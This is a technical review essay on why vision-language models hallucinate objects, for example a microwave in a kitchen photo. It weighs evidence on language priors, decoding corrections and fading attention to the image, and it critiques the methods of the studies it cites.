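Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen with an oven, a fridge, a sink and a bare counter. Even if the vision encoder processes the image correctly, the caption may mention a microwave on the counter. The usual explanation is that the model relies on a language prior, meaning what it expects from text and training statistics alone, without the image. Because kitchens often have microwaves, the prior makes the model likely to mention one.

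A language prior could explain almost any plausible mistake, which makes this explanation hard to test. A proper test has to measure which answer the prior favored, and then determine whether the prior overrode good visual evidence or filled in for poor evidence.

### Where the expectations come from

The microwave is a case of co-occurrence bias, in which the model mentions an object because it has learned that the object tends to appear with others in the image. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, scored each caption by adding up how strongly its invented objects co-occur with others in a collection of descriptions. Captions with hallucinations tended to score higher, but this is weak evidence because the sum grows with the number of invented objects. However, *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports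 that a model often added a person, a cup or a bottle to pictures that had a dining table and none of the three. Li, Zhou and colleagues also found that absent objects get higher output scores the more often they accompany the objects in the picture.

Only one experiment here changed the training statistics. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (Biten, Gómez and Karatzas, 2021) altered training captions to even out which objects appeared together, and the captioning models trained on them described fewer objects that were not in the image. So the statistics cause some hallucinations, at least in systems much smaller than today's.

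Commonsense expectations are about how things normally are, for example that dogs have one head and hands have five fingers. When shown a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs, LLaVA-1.5-13B answered that there were seven, and it gave the same answer without the picture.

Some models also tend to answer "yes" whatever the question. Asking about a microwave and a zebra in a kitchen image that contains neither can separate this bias from the effect of co-occurrence. A model misled only by co-occurrence will say "yes" to the microwave and "no" to the zebra, while a model biased towards "yes" will say "yes" to both. A "yes" bias also can't explain why a model mentions a microwave in a caption, since nobody asked about one.

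An expectation can also start from the image. *HalLoc* (2025) distinguishes a language prior, where the question $Q$ alone makes the false answer likelier than the true one, from a language-image prior, where the question and the image $I$ do so together:

$$P(A_{\text{false}} \mid Q) > P(A_{\text{true}} \mid Q) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(A_{\text{false}} \mid I, Q) > P(A_{\text{true}} \mid I, Q).$$

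Part of what researchers call a language prior begins with the model recognising something in the image correctly. The prompt "Describe this image" doesn't mention a kitchen, so the model can only predict a microwave once it has recognised the oven and the fridge, or has written the word "kitchen". *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that masking the image tokens that cue a prior improved accuracy on all five tasks for both models, more than masking random tokens did.

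### Comparing answers with and without the image

In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues argue that the language model, rather than the encoder, causes object hallucination. They took the random POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 got wrong and used its encoder, CLIP, to compare each image with the sentence "A photo of a [object]". CLIP was correct 83.0 per cent of the time, with an F1 of 90.4, and they concluded that the encoder can detect the objects.

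They also report a precision of 83.7 per cent and a recall of 98.3 per cent, which are only possible if about 82 per cent of these questions concerned objects that were present but that LLaVA-1.5 had denied. Answering "yes" every time would therefore have scored about 82 per cent too. On the remaining questions, where the model had accepted an absent object, the same figures imply that CLIP was right only about 15 per cent of the time. The test suggests that the encoder had registered objects the model overlooked, but it gives almost no evidence that the encoder had the right information about objects the model invented. The detector that Shang and colleagues attached to MiniGPT-v2's encoder is better evidence, though they didn't separate overlooked objects from invented ones either.

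Their second experiment measured the prior's influence. Let $p_m$ be the model's distribution over next tokens when it has the image and $p_u$ its distribution from text alone. They compared the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure Zhang used for blurred images:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_m \,\|\, p_u) = \sum_y p_m(y) \log \frac{p_m(y)}{p_u(y)}$$

The value depends on which distribution comes first, so they computed it both ways. They also computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version that compares each distribution with the average of the two.

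| LLaVA-1.5-7B's answer | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_m \| p_u)$ | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_u \| p_m)$ | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.20 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Wrong | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

When the model was wrong, its answer was much closer to what it would have said without the image. Ren and colleagues take this as confirmation that priors cause the errors, but an unsure model would produce the same pattern. Without the image, LLaVA-1.5-7B got 47.6 per cent of these questions right, which is about chance. Suppose $p_u$ is an even split between "yes" and "no". If a clear view of the counter moves the model to 95 per cent "no", the divergence is 0.49. If a poor view moves it only to 60 per cent, the divergence is 0.02. The second answer is far closer to the text-only one and more likely to be wrong, but this is because the model got little information from the image, since the prior favours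 neither answer.

Their remedy follows from the same comparison. At each step the model runs twice, with and without the image, and the method combines the two sets of logits, $l_m$ and $l_u$:

$$l = l_m + \alpha\,(l_m - l_u).$$

The text-only run also receives the caption written so far, so after "a kitchen with an oven, a fridge and a" it assigns "microwave" a high probability. In the basic version, $\alpha$ is 1. The fuller version, NoLan-Plus, raises $\alpha$ when the two distributions are close, using $\alpha = 0.8\,(\tanh(1/\gamma) + 1)$, where $\gamma$ is the mean of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences. At the average divergences in the table, $\alpha$ is about 1.59 for wrong answers and 1.45 for correct ones, which is only a slight difference.

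Strictly, this method amplifies the image's contribution and leaves the prior unchanged, although Ren and colleagues describe it as suppressing the prior. Suppose the text favours "microwave" over "toaster" by 2 logits and the image adds 1 logit in favour of "toaster", so "microwave" wins by 1. With $\alpha = 1$ the image's contribution doubles and the two words tie, and with $\alpha = 1.59$ "toaster" wins by about 0.6. If the image's contribution had favoured the wrong word, the method would have amplified that too.

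On COCO images, NoLan-Plus raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 83.3 to 87.1 per cent on random POPE questions and from 79.0 to 83.8 per cent on adversarial ones. On the random questions, false "yes" answers fell from roughly 93 to 32 out of 1,500.

Most of NoLan's original gain probably came from removing randomness. The baseline used sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability, so a model that gives the right answer a probability of 70 per cent still gets it wrong three times in ten. NoLan sharpens the distribution, which alone would remove many of these errors. In *FADE*, Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same benchmark with greedy decoding and no correction method. It scored 88.5 per cent on the random questions and 85.1 on the adversarial ones, slightly better than NoLan-Plus. The wording of the prompts may account for some of that. But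 in *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence*, Chen, Hu and Luo (2026) tested NoLan under greedy decoding on the newer Qwen3-VL-32B, and out of 9,000 POPE answers it corrected 299 wrong ones and made 273 right ones wrong.

### Feed-forward blocks in the middle layers

A comparison of outputs can't show where in the network the override happens. Guo and colleagues looked for the place in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They applied the logit lens to the hidden state before and after each attention step and each feed-forward block, and recorded how much that component changed the score of the correct answer relative to the wrong one. For a component in layer $l$,

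$$C^{(l)} = \Delta^{(l)}(\text{correct}) - \Delta^{(l)}(\text{incorrect}),$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in a word's logit. A positive value means that the component favoured the right answer. They did this for 50 adversarial POPE questions, of which the model answered 40 correctly and 10 wrongly, and summed over layers:

| Model's answer | Attention | All feed-forward blocks | Feed-forward, layers 16–22 | Feed-forward, layer 18 |
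|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (40) | +1.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 | +6.0 |
| Wrong (10) | +0.8 | −2.0 | −3.5 | −2.4 |

Attention favoured the right answer even when the model got it wrong. The feed-forward blocks of layers 16 to 22 then shifted the model away from that answer, and the logit lens showed it losing probability in the later layers. Guo and colleagues conclude that attention gathers visual evidence and these blocks add the prior that overrides it. In the kitchen example, attention would supply evidence of an empty counter, and the feed-forward block of layer 18 would make "microwave" more likely.

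Ten wrong answers are too few to establish this. One or two unusual questions could move the average a long way, and the paper reports no spread. Even if the blocks had pushed the wrong way in all ten cases, a 95 per cent confidence interval for how often this happens would still run from 69 to 100 per cent. Ten cases are enough to suggest where to look in one model on one kind of question.

Sorting the questions by outcome also creates a problem that more data wouldn't fix. Some component had to favour the wrong answer in the second row, because those answers were wrong. The same blocks contributed most to the right answers in the first row, which suggests that the model settles on an answer in layers 16 to 22, whether right or wrong. Showing that the blocks contribute a language prior would require running the model without the image to see whether they push the same way, and Guo and colleagues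 report no such run. A language-like signal late in the network doesn't have to be a prior either. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026), a layer-by-layer study of the same model, finds that purely visual information is lowest in layers 20 to 32 because the text tokens have already absorbed it.

Their remedy, also called FADE, scales down the output of one feed-forward block. If $\tilde h$ is the hidden state after attention, the next layer receives

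$$h^{(l+1)} = \tilde h^{(l)} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{FFN}^{(l)}(\tilde h^{(l)}).$$

Weakening a block in layers 16 to 22 helped only in some cases, though it should help in every case if those blocks are the source of the prior. With $\alpha = 0.5$, layer 18 raised the average POPE F1 from 85.97 to 86.22, but four of the seven layers in the band lowered it, and layer 14, outside the band, did almost as well as layer 18. The best setting reached only 86.31. Removing layer 20's block entirely cut the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 49.8 to 46.6 per cent, with some loss of real objects, while removing any single block from layers 11 to 19 raised that share.

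Results on other models are also mixed. On the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the best layer was 34 of 40, which is 85 per cent of the way through the model. Guo and colleagues wrongly describe this as proportionally equivalent to layer 18 of 32, which is 56 per cent of the way through. Among newer models, the share of captions that mention an absent object fell slightly for Qwen3-VL, stayed the same for Qwen2.5-VL and rose from 29.2 to 31.0 per cent for InternVL3. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) also suggests that feed-forward blocks are not the main source of prior-based answers, since removing certain attention heads changed 68 to 96 per cent of them and removing feed-forward blocks usually changed far fewer.

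### When the picture breaks the rule

Chen, Hu and Luo tested stronger conflicts than a kitchen without a microwave, which is only mildly surprising. They used 300 pairs of images, with one image showing the ordinary state (a dog with one head) and the other an atypical one (a dog with two). Both images in a pair come with the same question and the same possible answers. To estimate the prior, they scored the answers without any image and noted which scored highest.

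On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-VL-32B answered correctly on 96.5 per cent of the ordinary images and 66.5 per cent of the atypical ones. When it erred on an atypical image, it chose the answer it had favoured without the image 70 per cent of the time. LLaVA-1.6-34B did so 77 per cent of the time. If the errors had been spread evenly across the three wrong options, these figures could not have exceeded about a third. This concentration of errors is better evidence for a prior than a small divergence, because uncertainty alone would scatter them.

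The match was above 90 per cent on yes/no questions, but it means less there because these questions have only one wrong answer and the original wording always put the ordinary claim first ("five rather than six"). A model that leaned towards "yes" would therefore look as if it had common sense. To test this, Chen, Hu and Luo swapped the order of the claims. Qwen's text-only answer favoured the ordinary state in both orders for 57 per cent of the questions, and LLaVA's for 47 per cent. With more convoluted wording, these figures fell to 24 per cent and zero.

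Their remedy, Selective Prior Calibration, subtracts each answer's text-only score $s_P$ from its score with the image $s_I$:

$$s_C(y) = s_I(y) - \lambda\, s_P(y).$$

Under greedy decoding, NoLan with $\alpha = 1$ ranks the answers exactly as this formula does with $\lambda = 0.5$. The new method instead learns $\lambda$ for each question from 13 features, such as the model's confidence in each run, and replaces the original answer only if the corrected one scores clearly higher. On multiple choice, Qwen's accuracy on atypical images rose from 66.5 to 74.3 per cent, and its accuracy on ordinary ones barely changed. The method needs a fixed list of answers, so it can't write captions.

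In a control with deliberately wrong priors, subtracting another question's text-only scores, or an average over many questions, removed nearly all of the multiple-choice gain. On yes/no questions, subtracting the average still improved results by 20.9 points, compared with 23.9 for the correct scores. Most of the yes/no gain therefore came from correcting a general lean towards one answer, whereas the multiple-choice gain came from correcting what the model expected in the particular case. On POPE, the method changed only 17 of 9,000 answers and made 11 of those worse, so Qwen3-VL's errors there seldom resemble the kind it makes on an image of a two-headed dog.

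### Answers about images that are not there

Models will also answer questions about an image they haven't been given. Asadi and colleagues (2026) called such answers mirages. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) asked in *Mirage Probes* whether models also do this when they have an image but don't use it.

They ran each question with and without its image. If both runs gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the response mirage-like. If the output without the image stated that the model couldn't answer, they labelled the response not mirage-like. They then trained linear probes on hidden states from the runs with the image, using paraphrases of the same question that had received different labels. On three benchmarks combined, the probes were right 72 per cent of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 61 per cent for Qwen3-VL-32B, while guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.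 A classifier given only the text reached 65 and 52 per cent. Probes trained on the difference between the two runs did much better, reaching 97 per cent on one benchmark, but the labels also came from comparing the two runs.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that two mechanisms lead models to answer questions about images they were not given. When asked "What colour is the microwave?" with no picture attached, a model might say "black" because that is a common answer, which they call textual bias. Or it might form hidden states like those a real kitchen photograph would produce and answer from them, which they call a spurious image. To tell the two apart, they measured how much the question's text raises the log-probability of the correct answer compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?". For Ovis, the text raised it by 1.20 on a general exam benchmark and lowered it by 0.41 on questions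 about radiology images. The radiology questions still produced many mirages, nearly all on questions that a person couldn't answer without the image, so text alone seems a poor explanation for them.

They rightly present this as a hypothesis, since they changed nothing inside the models. The label is also doubtful, because matching answers with and without the image can mean that the model ignored the image or that the image agreed with its guess. For example, a model that uses an image of a kitchen with a black microwave will say "black", but it would have said the same without the image.

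### Weak evidence or ignored evidence

The same ambiguity affects all of this work. In the microwave and toaster example, the text favoured "microwave" by 2 logits. If the picture is clear and the model uses it fully, the image might favour "toaster" by 3 logits, and "toaster" wins. If the toaster is blurred, the image might favour it by only 1, and "microwave" wins. The image might also contribute only 1 when the toaster is perfectly clear but the later layers make little use of it. The last two cases produce the same output and the same divergence from the text-only answer, so telling them apart requires looking inside the model or changing the picture.

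*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) compares the hidden states of ten models on paired pictures, such as a blue banana and a yellow one. The colour changed the hidden states about as much when a model wrongly answered "yellow" as when it correctly answered "blue", with ratios between 0.81 and 1.20. This favours the explanation that the models registered the colour but ignored it, although the difference in hidden states may reflect things other than colour.

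*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained probes to read a count from the hidden state of the last prompt token when models were shown altered pictures of familiar things. Among errors where the model gave the usual count instead of the one shown, the probe assigned the true count more than half the probability at some middle layer in 49.8 per cent of cases for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 62.5 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter one. So in roughly half of the errors, the right count was present in the middle layers, but later layers replaced it with the usual one. In the other errors, the probe never gave the true count that much probability, so weak visual evidence may still explain them.

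A more direct test is to change the text while keeping the picture fixed. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) reports that all five models tested were less accurate when the prior was very strong, even on items where they had answered every check on the visual evidence correctly. Rewording a caption to weaken the prior could change the final answer without changing the results of those checks. The researchers selected the cases for rewording, so this shows that a prior can change a model's answer, but not how often it does.

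Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied both the prior and the visual evidence in *DO-Bench*. They generated 124 scenes, each containing an unexpected object and missing an expected one that they had edited out, much like the missing microwave. To strengthen the prior, the prompt first claimed that the unexpected object was absent, using "I suspect", "I believe" or "I am certain". To strengthen the evidence, they cropped the picture around the object. In four InternVL2.5 models, denials that the object was there rose with the pressure from the prompt at every level of evidence and fell with closer crops at every level of pressure, and the curves were roughly parallel. The effects of a false claim and a poor view therefore seem to add up, much as the logits do in the kitchen example. The "prior" here is a user's assertion, though, so a model that accepts it may be deferring to the user more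 than following its training statistics.

Their results on scale are mixed. They score robustness from 0 to 100 by averaging errors over all levels of pressure, including none, so poor perception also lowers the score, and a model that always answered "no" would get 50. Qwen2.5-VL's score rose from 53 to 62 as it grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters. InternVL2.5 peaked at 66 with 8 billion parameters and scored 64 with 78 billion, while LLaVA-1.5 fell from 22 to 14 from its smaller to its larger version. Qwen2.5-VL's score on the cropped pictures dropped from 89 to 81 as it grew, which does not support Wang, Chen and colleagues' claim that larger models gain more from clearer evidence. The three closed models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored between 81 and 91 on robustness, well above every open model in the test.

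## Do models attend less to the image as they write, and does that cause hallucination?

Attention to the image falls as models write, but it is much less clear that this causes hallucinations. A model is more likely to follow its language prior when the image contributes little to the next word. Many researchers think the image contributes less as a response gets longer, because the model attends more to its own text, and that this is why invented objects cluster late in captions.

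### Why the share falls

Many studies average the visual attention share over a model's $L$ layers and $H$ heads. If $a^{(l,h)}_{t,j}$ is the weight that the token at step $t$ gives to token $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of image tokens, then

$$S_t = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{I}} a^{(l,h)}_{t,j}.$$

Every new text token competes with the image for a fixed total of attention. As a toy example, suppose a head gives every token exactly the same score, and the input has 576 image tokens and 40 prompt tokens:

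| Tokens generated so far | All tokens | Visual attention share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 616 | 576/616 = 94% |
| 100 | 716 | 576/716 = 80% |
| 500 | 1,116 | 576/1,116 = 52% |

The image tokens' share fell by almost half even though their scores never changed. Real attention heads don't score all tokens equally. If each text token got ten times the weight of an image token, the image tokens' share would start at 59 per cent and end below 10 per cent.

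Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *IKOD*, measured how attention to the image declined as eight open models captioned 500 COCO images. They cut each caption into 20 equal parts and compared the first with the last. The share of attention on the image fell by between 53 and 80 per cent in seven of the models and by 26 per cent in InstructBLIP. In each of the three models for which they show individual attention heads, the share fell in at least 91 per cent of the heads, so a few unusual heads don't explain the trend.

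They attribute the decline to the dilution in the toy example, but dilution alone doesn't fit their numbers. If all tokens had equal scores, a 100-token caption would lower the image's share of attention in LLaVA-1.5 by only 14 per cent of its starting value. InstructBLIP passes just 32 image tokens to its language model, so its share would fall from 44 to 19 per cent, a loss of more than half, yet it lost the least of the eight models. The dilution argument assumes a fixed query, but each generated token has its own query, so the scores must also change during the caption.

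*IKOD* shortens the text that competes with the image for attention. At each step, it picks out the text tokens that attended least to the image, averages the stored keys and values of the tokens around each one, and runs the step again on the shortened text. It then adds the resulting logits to the original ones. In the toy example, merging the 540 text tokens in groups of five would raise the image's share of attention from 52 to 84 per cent. Yang and colleagues prove that merging never lowers this share for a fixed query, and report fewer hallucinations on CHAIR, POPE and AMBER.

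The gain on POPE is a problem for their explanation. When a model answers a yes/no question, it hasn't written anything yet, so the method can only merge parts of the prompt, and attention to the image hasn't declined. In captions, merging also blurs what the model wrote earlier, which would help if false statements in that text were causing the hallucinations instead.

### Do invented objects get less attention?

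Across the eight models, hallucinated mentions came 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points later in the caption than real ones, and their visual attention share was 0.1 to 9.7 per cent lower. The difference in attention is small, and position could account for all of it. If the share fell steadily by 60 per cent over a caption, it would drop by about 6 per cent of its starting value every 10 points, whether or not the object was real.

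Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, compare the decline to the way a distracted person's impression of a picture blurs. They too found that the share of attention on the image falls steadily in several models. Hallucinated words clustered late in the response, and words in the lowest 30 per cent of visual attention were markedly more likely to be hallucinations. But low-attention words are mostly late words, so this result doesn't separate the effect of attention from that of position either.

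They also found that attention is more scattered when the object is invented. In one picture, attention for "computer", which was really there, settled on the computer, while attention for an invented "potted plant" spread over the whole image. They measured the spread with the entropy $-\sum_i a_i \log a_i$, where $a_i$ is the weight on image patch $i$. These weights add up to the visual attention share instead of 1, so the entropy also rises when the model attends more to the image. With attention spread evenly over 576 patches, it is 1.59 at a share of 0.2 and 2.27 at 0.3. The higher entropy of hallucinated words could therefore partly reflect more attention to the image, which is the opposite of what the fading account predicts.

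A clearer gap appears in particular layers. In *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 2,000 COCO images and collected 4,397 words for real objects and 1,842 for invented ones. For each word, they summed the share of attention on the image across layers 5 to 18. The sum was higher on average for real objects and detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.74, so the two groups still overlapped considerably.

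Jiang and colleagues chose these layers by using the logit lens to decode the image tokens into words. The words are unrelated to the tokens' image patches in layers 5 to 18 but match them in layers 19 to 26. They infer that the model gathers visual information for an object word in the earlier layers and interprets it in the later ones, so gathering too little leads to errors in interpretation.

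Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, went back to the same model and layers with 5,000 COCO images and compared words at the same position in the caption. At most positions, invented objects received as much attention as real ones or more. The overall average still favoured real objects, which is an instance of Simpson's paradox, where a trend within every group reverses once the groups are pooled. Made-up numbers show how this works:

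| | Early in the caption | Late in the caption | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 0.30 (80% of mentions) | 0.10 (20% of mentions) | 0.26 |
| Invented objects | 0.32 (20% of mentions) | 0.12 (80% of mentions) | 0.16 |

In both columns, the model attends more to the image when it writes an invented object than when it writes a real one. But most invented objects come late in the description, when attention to the image is low for every word, so their overall average is lower.

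Repetition also distorts the comparison between real and invented objects. A model attends more to the image when it first mentions an object than when it repeats it, and it tends to repeat real objects but mention invented ones only once. This raises the attention measured for invented objects relative to real ones at any given position. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at equal positions, the difference in attention largely disappeared.

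The attention sum over layers 5 to 18 was one of the detectors that Chen and colleagues found to rely on a word's position in the caption. It did slightly worse than position alone on LLaVA-1.5, but four or five points better on Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4, so attention in newer models seems to carry some information beyond position. The researchers then asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the smallest and least obvious things in the picture first. Hallucinations moved to the start of the caption, and the detector's performance fell to near chance.

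Models may usually describe large, obvious objects first and small, hard-to-recognise ones later. Hallucinations would then be more common later in the description, when attention to the image is also lower, even if low attention did not cause them.

An experiment in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (Zheng, Qian and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. They cropped pictures to the central third and asked three models to caption them again. Hallucinations appeared proportionally earlier in the new captions. LLaVA-1.5 turns a cropped picture into the same 576 image tokens, so its attention to the image should be no more diluted at a given word than before. But the cropped pictures had fewer objects to describe, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model that runs out of things it recognises fills the rest of the caption with things it expects.

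They also added descriptions of the image to the prompt, and the more they added, the earlier the hallucinations appeared. This is weaker evidence because text in the prompt dilutes attention to the image just as generated text does, so the result fits both explanations.

### High attention at the moment of error

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, found that a model often attends strongly to the image while inventing an object, which should be rare if low attention caused hallucinations. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO images and followed the attention of each object word through the layers. These words attended mostly to text in layers 3 to 19, to the image in layers 20 to 27, and to text again in the final layers. In layers 20 to 27, words for real and invented objects attended to the image about equally, and both focused on specific regions.

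The difference was in what those regions contained. When the model wrote "suitcase" for a real suitcase, the logit lens decoded the most attended image tokens as fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it invented a cell phone, it attended to a blurry patch of ground that did not decode to anything like a phone. A detector that checks whether the attended tokens match the word reached an F1 of 0.79 on 500 images, compared with 0.68 for the attention sum from *Devils in Middle Layers*.

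This mismatch doesn't always occur, though. In Che and colleagues' fruit-stand picture, image tokens showing papaya decoded as "apple" and "orange", the same fruits the model then hallucinated, so a consistency check would have missed the error.

Wang, Yang and colleagues tested why the model attended to those regions by covering the patches it had attended to most when naming each invented object, then generating the caption again. In some cases, which the researchers call visual uncertainty, the object disappeared from the caption. These usually involved something ambiguous in the image, such as a round, ceramic-looking area that the model had called a bowl. In other cases the object stayed and attention moved to another part of the picture, as with a microwave in a kitchen that had none. They call these cases contextual prior and suggest that the model attends somewhere out of routine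 while the context determines the word. Visual uncertainty was about twice as common as contextual prior.

The ratio is consistent with Che and colleagues' result that zeroing a few image tokens removed most invented objects, but both categories may include objects that don't fit their names. A new caption has new wording, so some invented objects would vanish even if the mask covered an irrelevant area, and measuring how many would require a comparison with random masks. An object that survives the mask may not come from a prior either, because the model's attention may have shifted to a second ambiguous patch.

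Their remedy masks the image regions the model attends to and, if the model still mentions the object, mixes the logit-lens reading of the most attended image token into the output. This cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that mention an absent object from 49.8 to 26.8 per cent, while coverage on AMBER stayed at about 51 per cent. If the model hallucinated because it attended too little to the image, hiding the parts it attends to most should have increased hallucination.

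Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *When Looking Is Not Enough*, examined individual wrong answers layer by layer. Asked whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered "yes" with a probability of 0.58. The logit lens showed "yes" overtaking "no" in the middle layers, while visual attention was high. Visual attention peaked at the layer that produced the wrong word. Across the wrong answers on a hallucination subset of MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions, the layer with the most visual attention favoured the correct answer only 7.7 per cent of the time.

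This shows that strong attention to the image doesn't prevent an error, but attention could still be related to errors. The researchers compared layers only within wrong answers, without comparing those answers to right ones. When the final answer is wrong, most late layers would favour it however much they attended to the image.

They propose a different signal, the Laplacian energy, which is high when the attention map changes sharply between neighbouring patches and low when it is smooth. The layer with the lowest energy favoured the correct answer 43 per cent of the time, which is far better than 7.7 per cent but below the 50 per cent expected from guessing "yes" or "no" at random.

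### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Layers | Comparison | Visual attention of invented objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | All | All object mentions, eight models | Slightly lower |
| Jiang and colleagues | 5–18 | All object mentions | Lower |
| Zohrabi and colleagues | 5–18 | Mentions at the same position | Equal or higher |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues | 20–27 | All object mentions | About equal |

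The last three rows all describe LLaVA-1.5-7B, and their results can all be true. There can be a gap in layers 5 to 18 and none in layers 20 to 27, and averaging over every layer, as in *IKOD*, would then show a small difference. The measures also differ. *HaloProbe* averages attention over only the 20 most attended patches, while the others add up attention to the whole image.

The measured decline in attention to the image depends on which words are counted. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that words that don't name objects barely attend to the image after the first two layers. Average attention over all words will therefore fall if later sentences name fewer objects, for instance because the caption ends with remarks about the mood of the scene. Measuring only object words would avoid this.

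Position is the most important of these factors. Invented objects come later in the caption, where attention tends to be lower, so equal averages in layers 20 to 27 would mean that an invented object gets more attention than a real one at the same position. This agrees with *HaloProbe* and casts doubt on the idea that total attention to the image separates real objects from invented ones. Particular attention heads may still go wrong while the total stays the same.

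### Has the model already absorbed the image?

Low attention to the image at a given word would do no harm if the model had already extracted the information it needed. Attention copies image information into the hidden states of text tokens, where the model can use it to generate later words.

In *What's in the Image?* (2024), researchers blocked attention from the generated words to the image, so visual information could reach them only through the prompt tokens. The descriptions still reached an F1 of 0.4. When the researchers instead blocked attention from the prompt tokens to the image, the descriptions failed completely, even though the generated words could still attend to the image. The prompt tokens seem to hold a rough summary of the image that the model needs, but the summary isn't enough for a good description.

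Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, tested eight models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL-3.5 and Molmo2 families, which wrote out their reasoning as they answered questions. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then fell. At a chosen point partway through the answer, Sammani and Deligiannis deleted the stored keys and values of all image tokens in every layer, leaving the model with only text.

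On WeMath, a set of visual maths problems, deleting the image after 50 tokens lowered accuracy by 3 to 9 points, and deleting it after 200 tokens lowered it by at most 1.3 points. On HallusionBench, which tests for visual illusions and hallucinations, deleting the image after 50 tokens lowered accuracy by less than two points. But on the logic puzzles of LogicVista, Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy dropped from 51.6 to 27.9 per cent when the image was deleted after 50 tokens, and to 46.0 per cent when it was deleted after 200.

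The results for late deletion overstate how well models do without the image, because many answers had already ended by then. Qwen3-VL-4B's answers on HallusionBench averaged 109 tokens, so deleting the image after 200 tokens changed almost nothing. Deleting it after 50 tokens is a more informative test, and the results suggest that models often absorb enough of the image early to answer one question about it.

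Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, tested when a model can do without the image. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-32B synthetic scenes of coloured shapes and asked questions such as how many green objects were in one quadrant. Blocking attention from the model's response to the image lowered accuracy when the model reasoned step by step, but not when it answered directly, because it had then already taken in the image while processing the question.

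Blocking the image before the model had named the colours it needed lowered accuracy. At that same point, replacing the image's stored keys and values with those of a recoloured scene moved the answers towards that scene's count. Neither intervention had a clear effect once the model had written the colours.

The model also kept visual information outside the words it wrote. Osaka and colleagues replayed the same 64 tokens of reasoning under two conditions, one in which the question's tokens could attend to the image and one in which they couldn't. They then blocked the image for everything after those 64 tokens. Accuracy fell by 6 points in the first condition and by 14 in the second. Because the text was identical, the 8-point difference must come from hidden states, although its 95 per cent interval runs from 1 to 15 points. The timing and replay results cover only one model and one kind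 of synthetic task.

Captions depend on the image for longer than these tasks do. A counting question needs a few facts, and once the model has written them down it can finish without the image. A caption needs a new fact from the image for every new object, because the text so far doesn't mention that object. Consistent with this, *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) found that removing the image tokens from an early layer onwards harmed caption writing more than single-token answers. So falling attention to the image may well be harmless in a long chain of reasoning but harmful in a long description.

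### Long chains of reasoning

Reasoning models write hundreds or thousands of tokens before they answer, so any harm from fading attention should be greatest in them. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) found that the reasoning models it tested hallucinated more than their non-reasoning counterparts and attended less to the image, especially in deeper layers. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) also reports that reasoning models attend less to the image than the models they were built from. In both comparisons, the models differ in training as well as in how much they write, so the lower attention may not be what causes the extra hallucinations.

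The evidence for a causal link comes from experiments that raise attention to the image. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), attention to the image fell to negligible levels during reasoning. The researchers then reinserted the image at regular intervals, or inserted sentences such as "I have to look back". Both methods immediately raised visual attention and improved the results, and the researchers concluded that "visual forgetting" is the fundamental cause of the models' poor performance. But a second copy of the image also supplies fresh visual information close to where the model needs it, and a sentence about looking back may prompt the model to recheck its reasoning. Inserting a blank image, or a sentence that asks for a recheck without mentioning the image, would show how much of the gain depends on attention to the image.

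*Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025) reports an experiment that cut off the reasoning of QVQ-72B, a large open reasoning model, at various points and had it finish without the image. Removing the image halfway through reduced accuracy only slightly. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had forgotten the image, but the result is just as likely if the model had already written down what it needed. The benchmark, MathVista, is also a lenient test because the model could answer 30.9 per cent of its questions from the text alone.

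Some errors clearly start in the reasoning. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026), models writing the final answer gave less than 4 per cent of their attention to the image and most of the rest to the reasoning. The hallucination rates of the reasoning and the answer had a correlation above 0.96. The models hallucinated about five times as much when their reasoning drifted into loose association. Low attention to the image while writing the answer is not a fault in itself, because an answer that summarises the reasoning has little need of the image. But the answer then repeats any errors in the reasoning, so the question is whether the model attended too little to the image when it first wrote the false statement.

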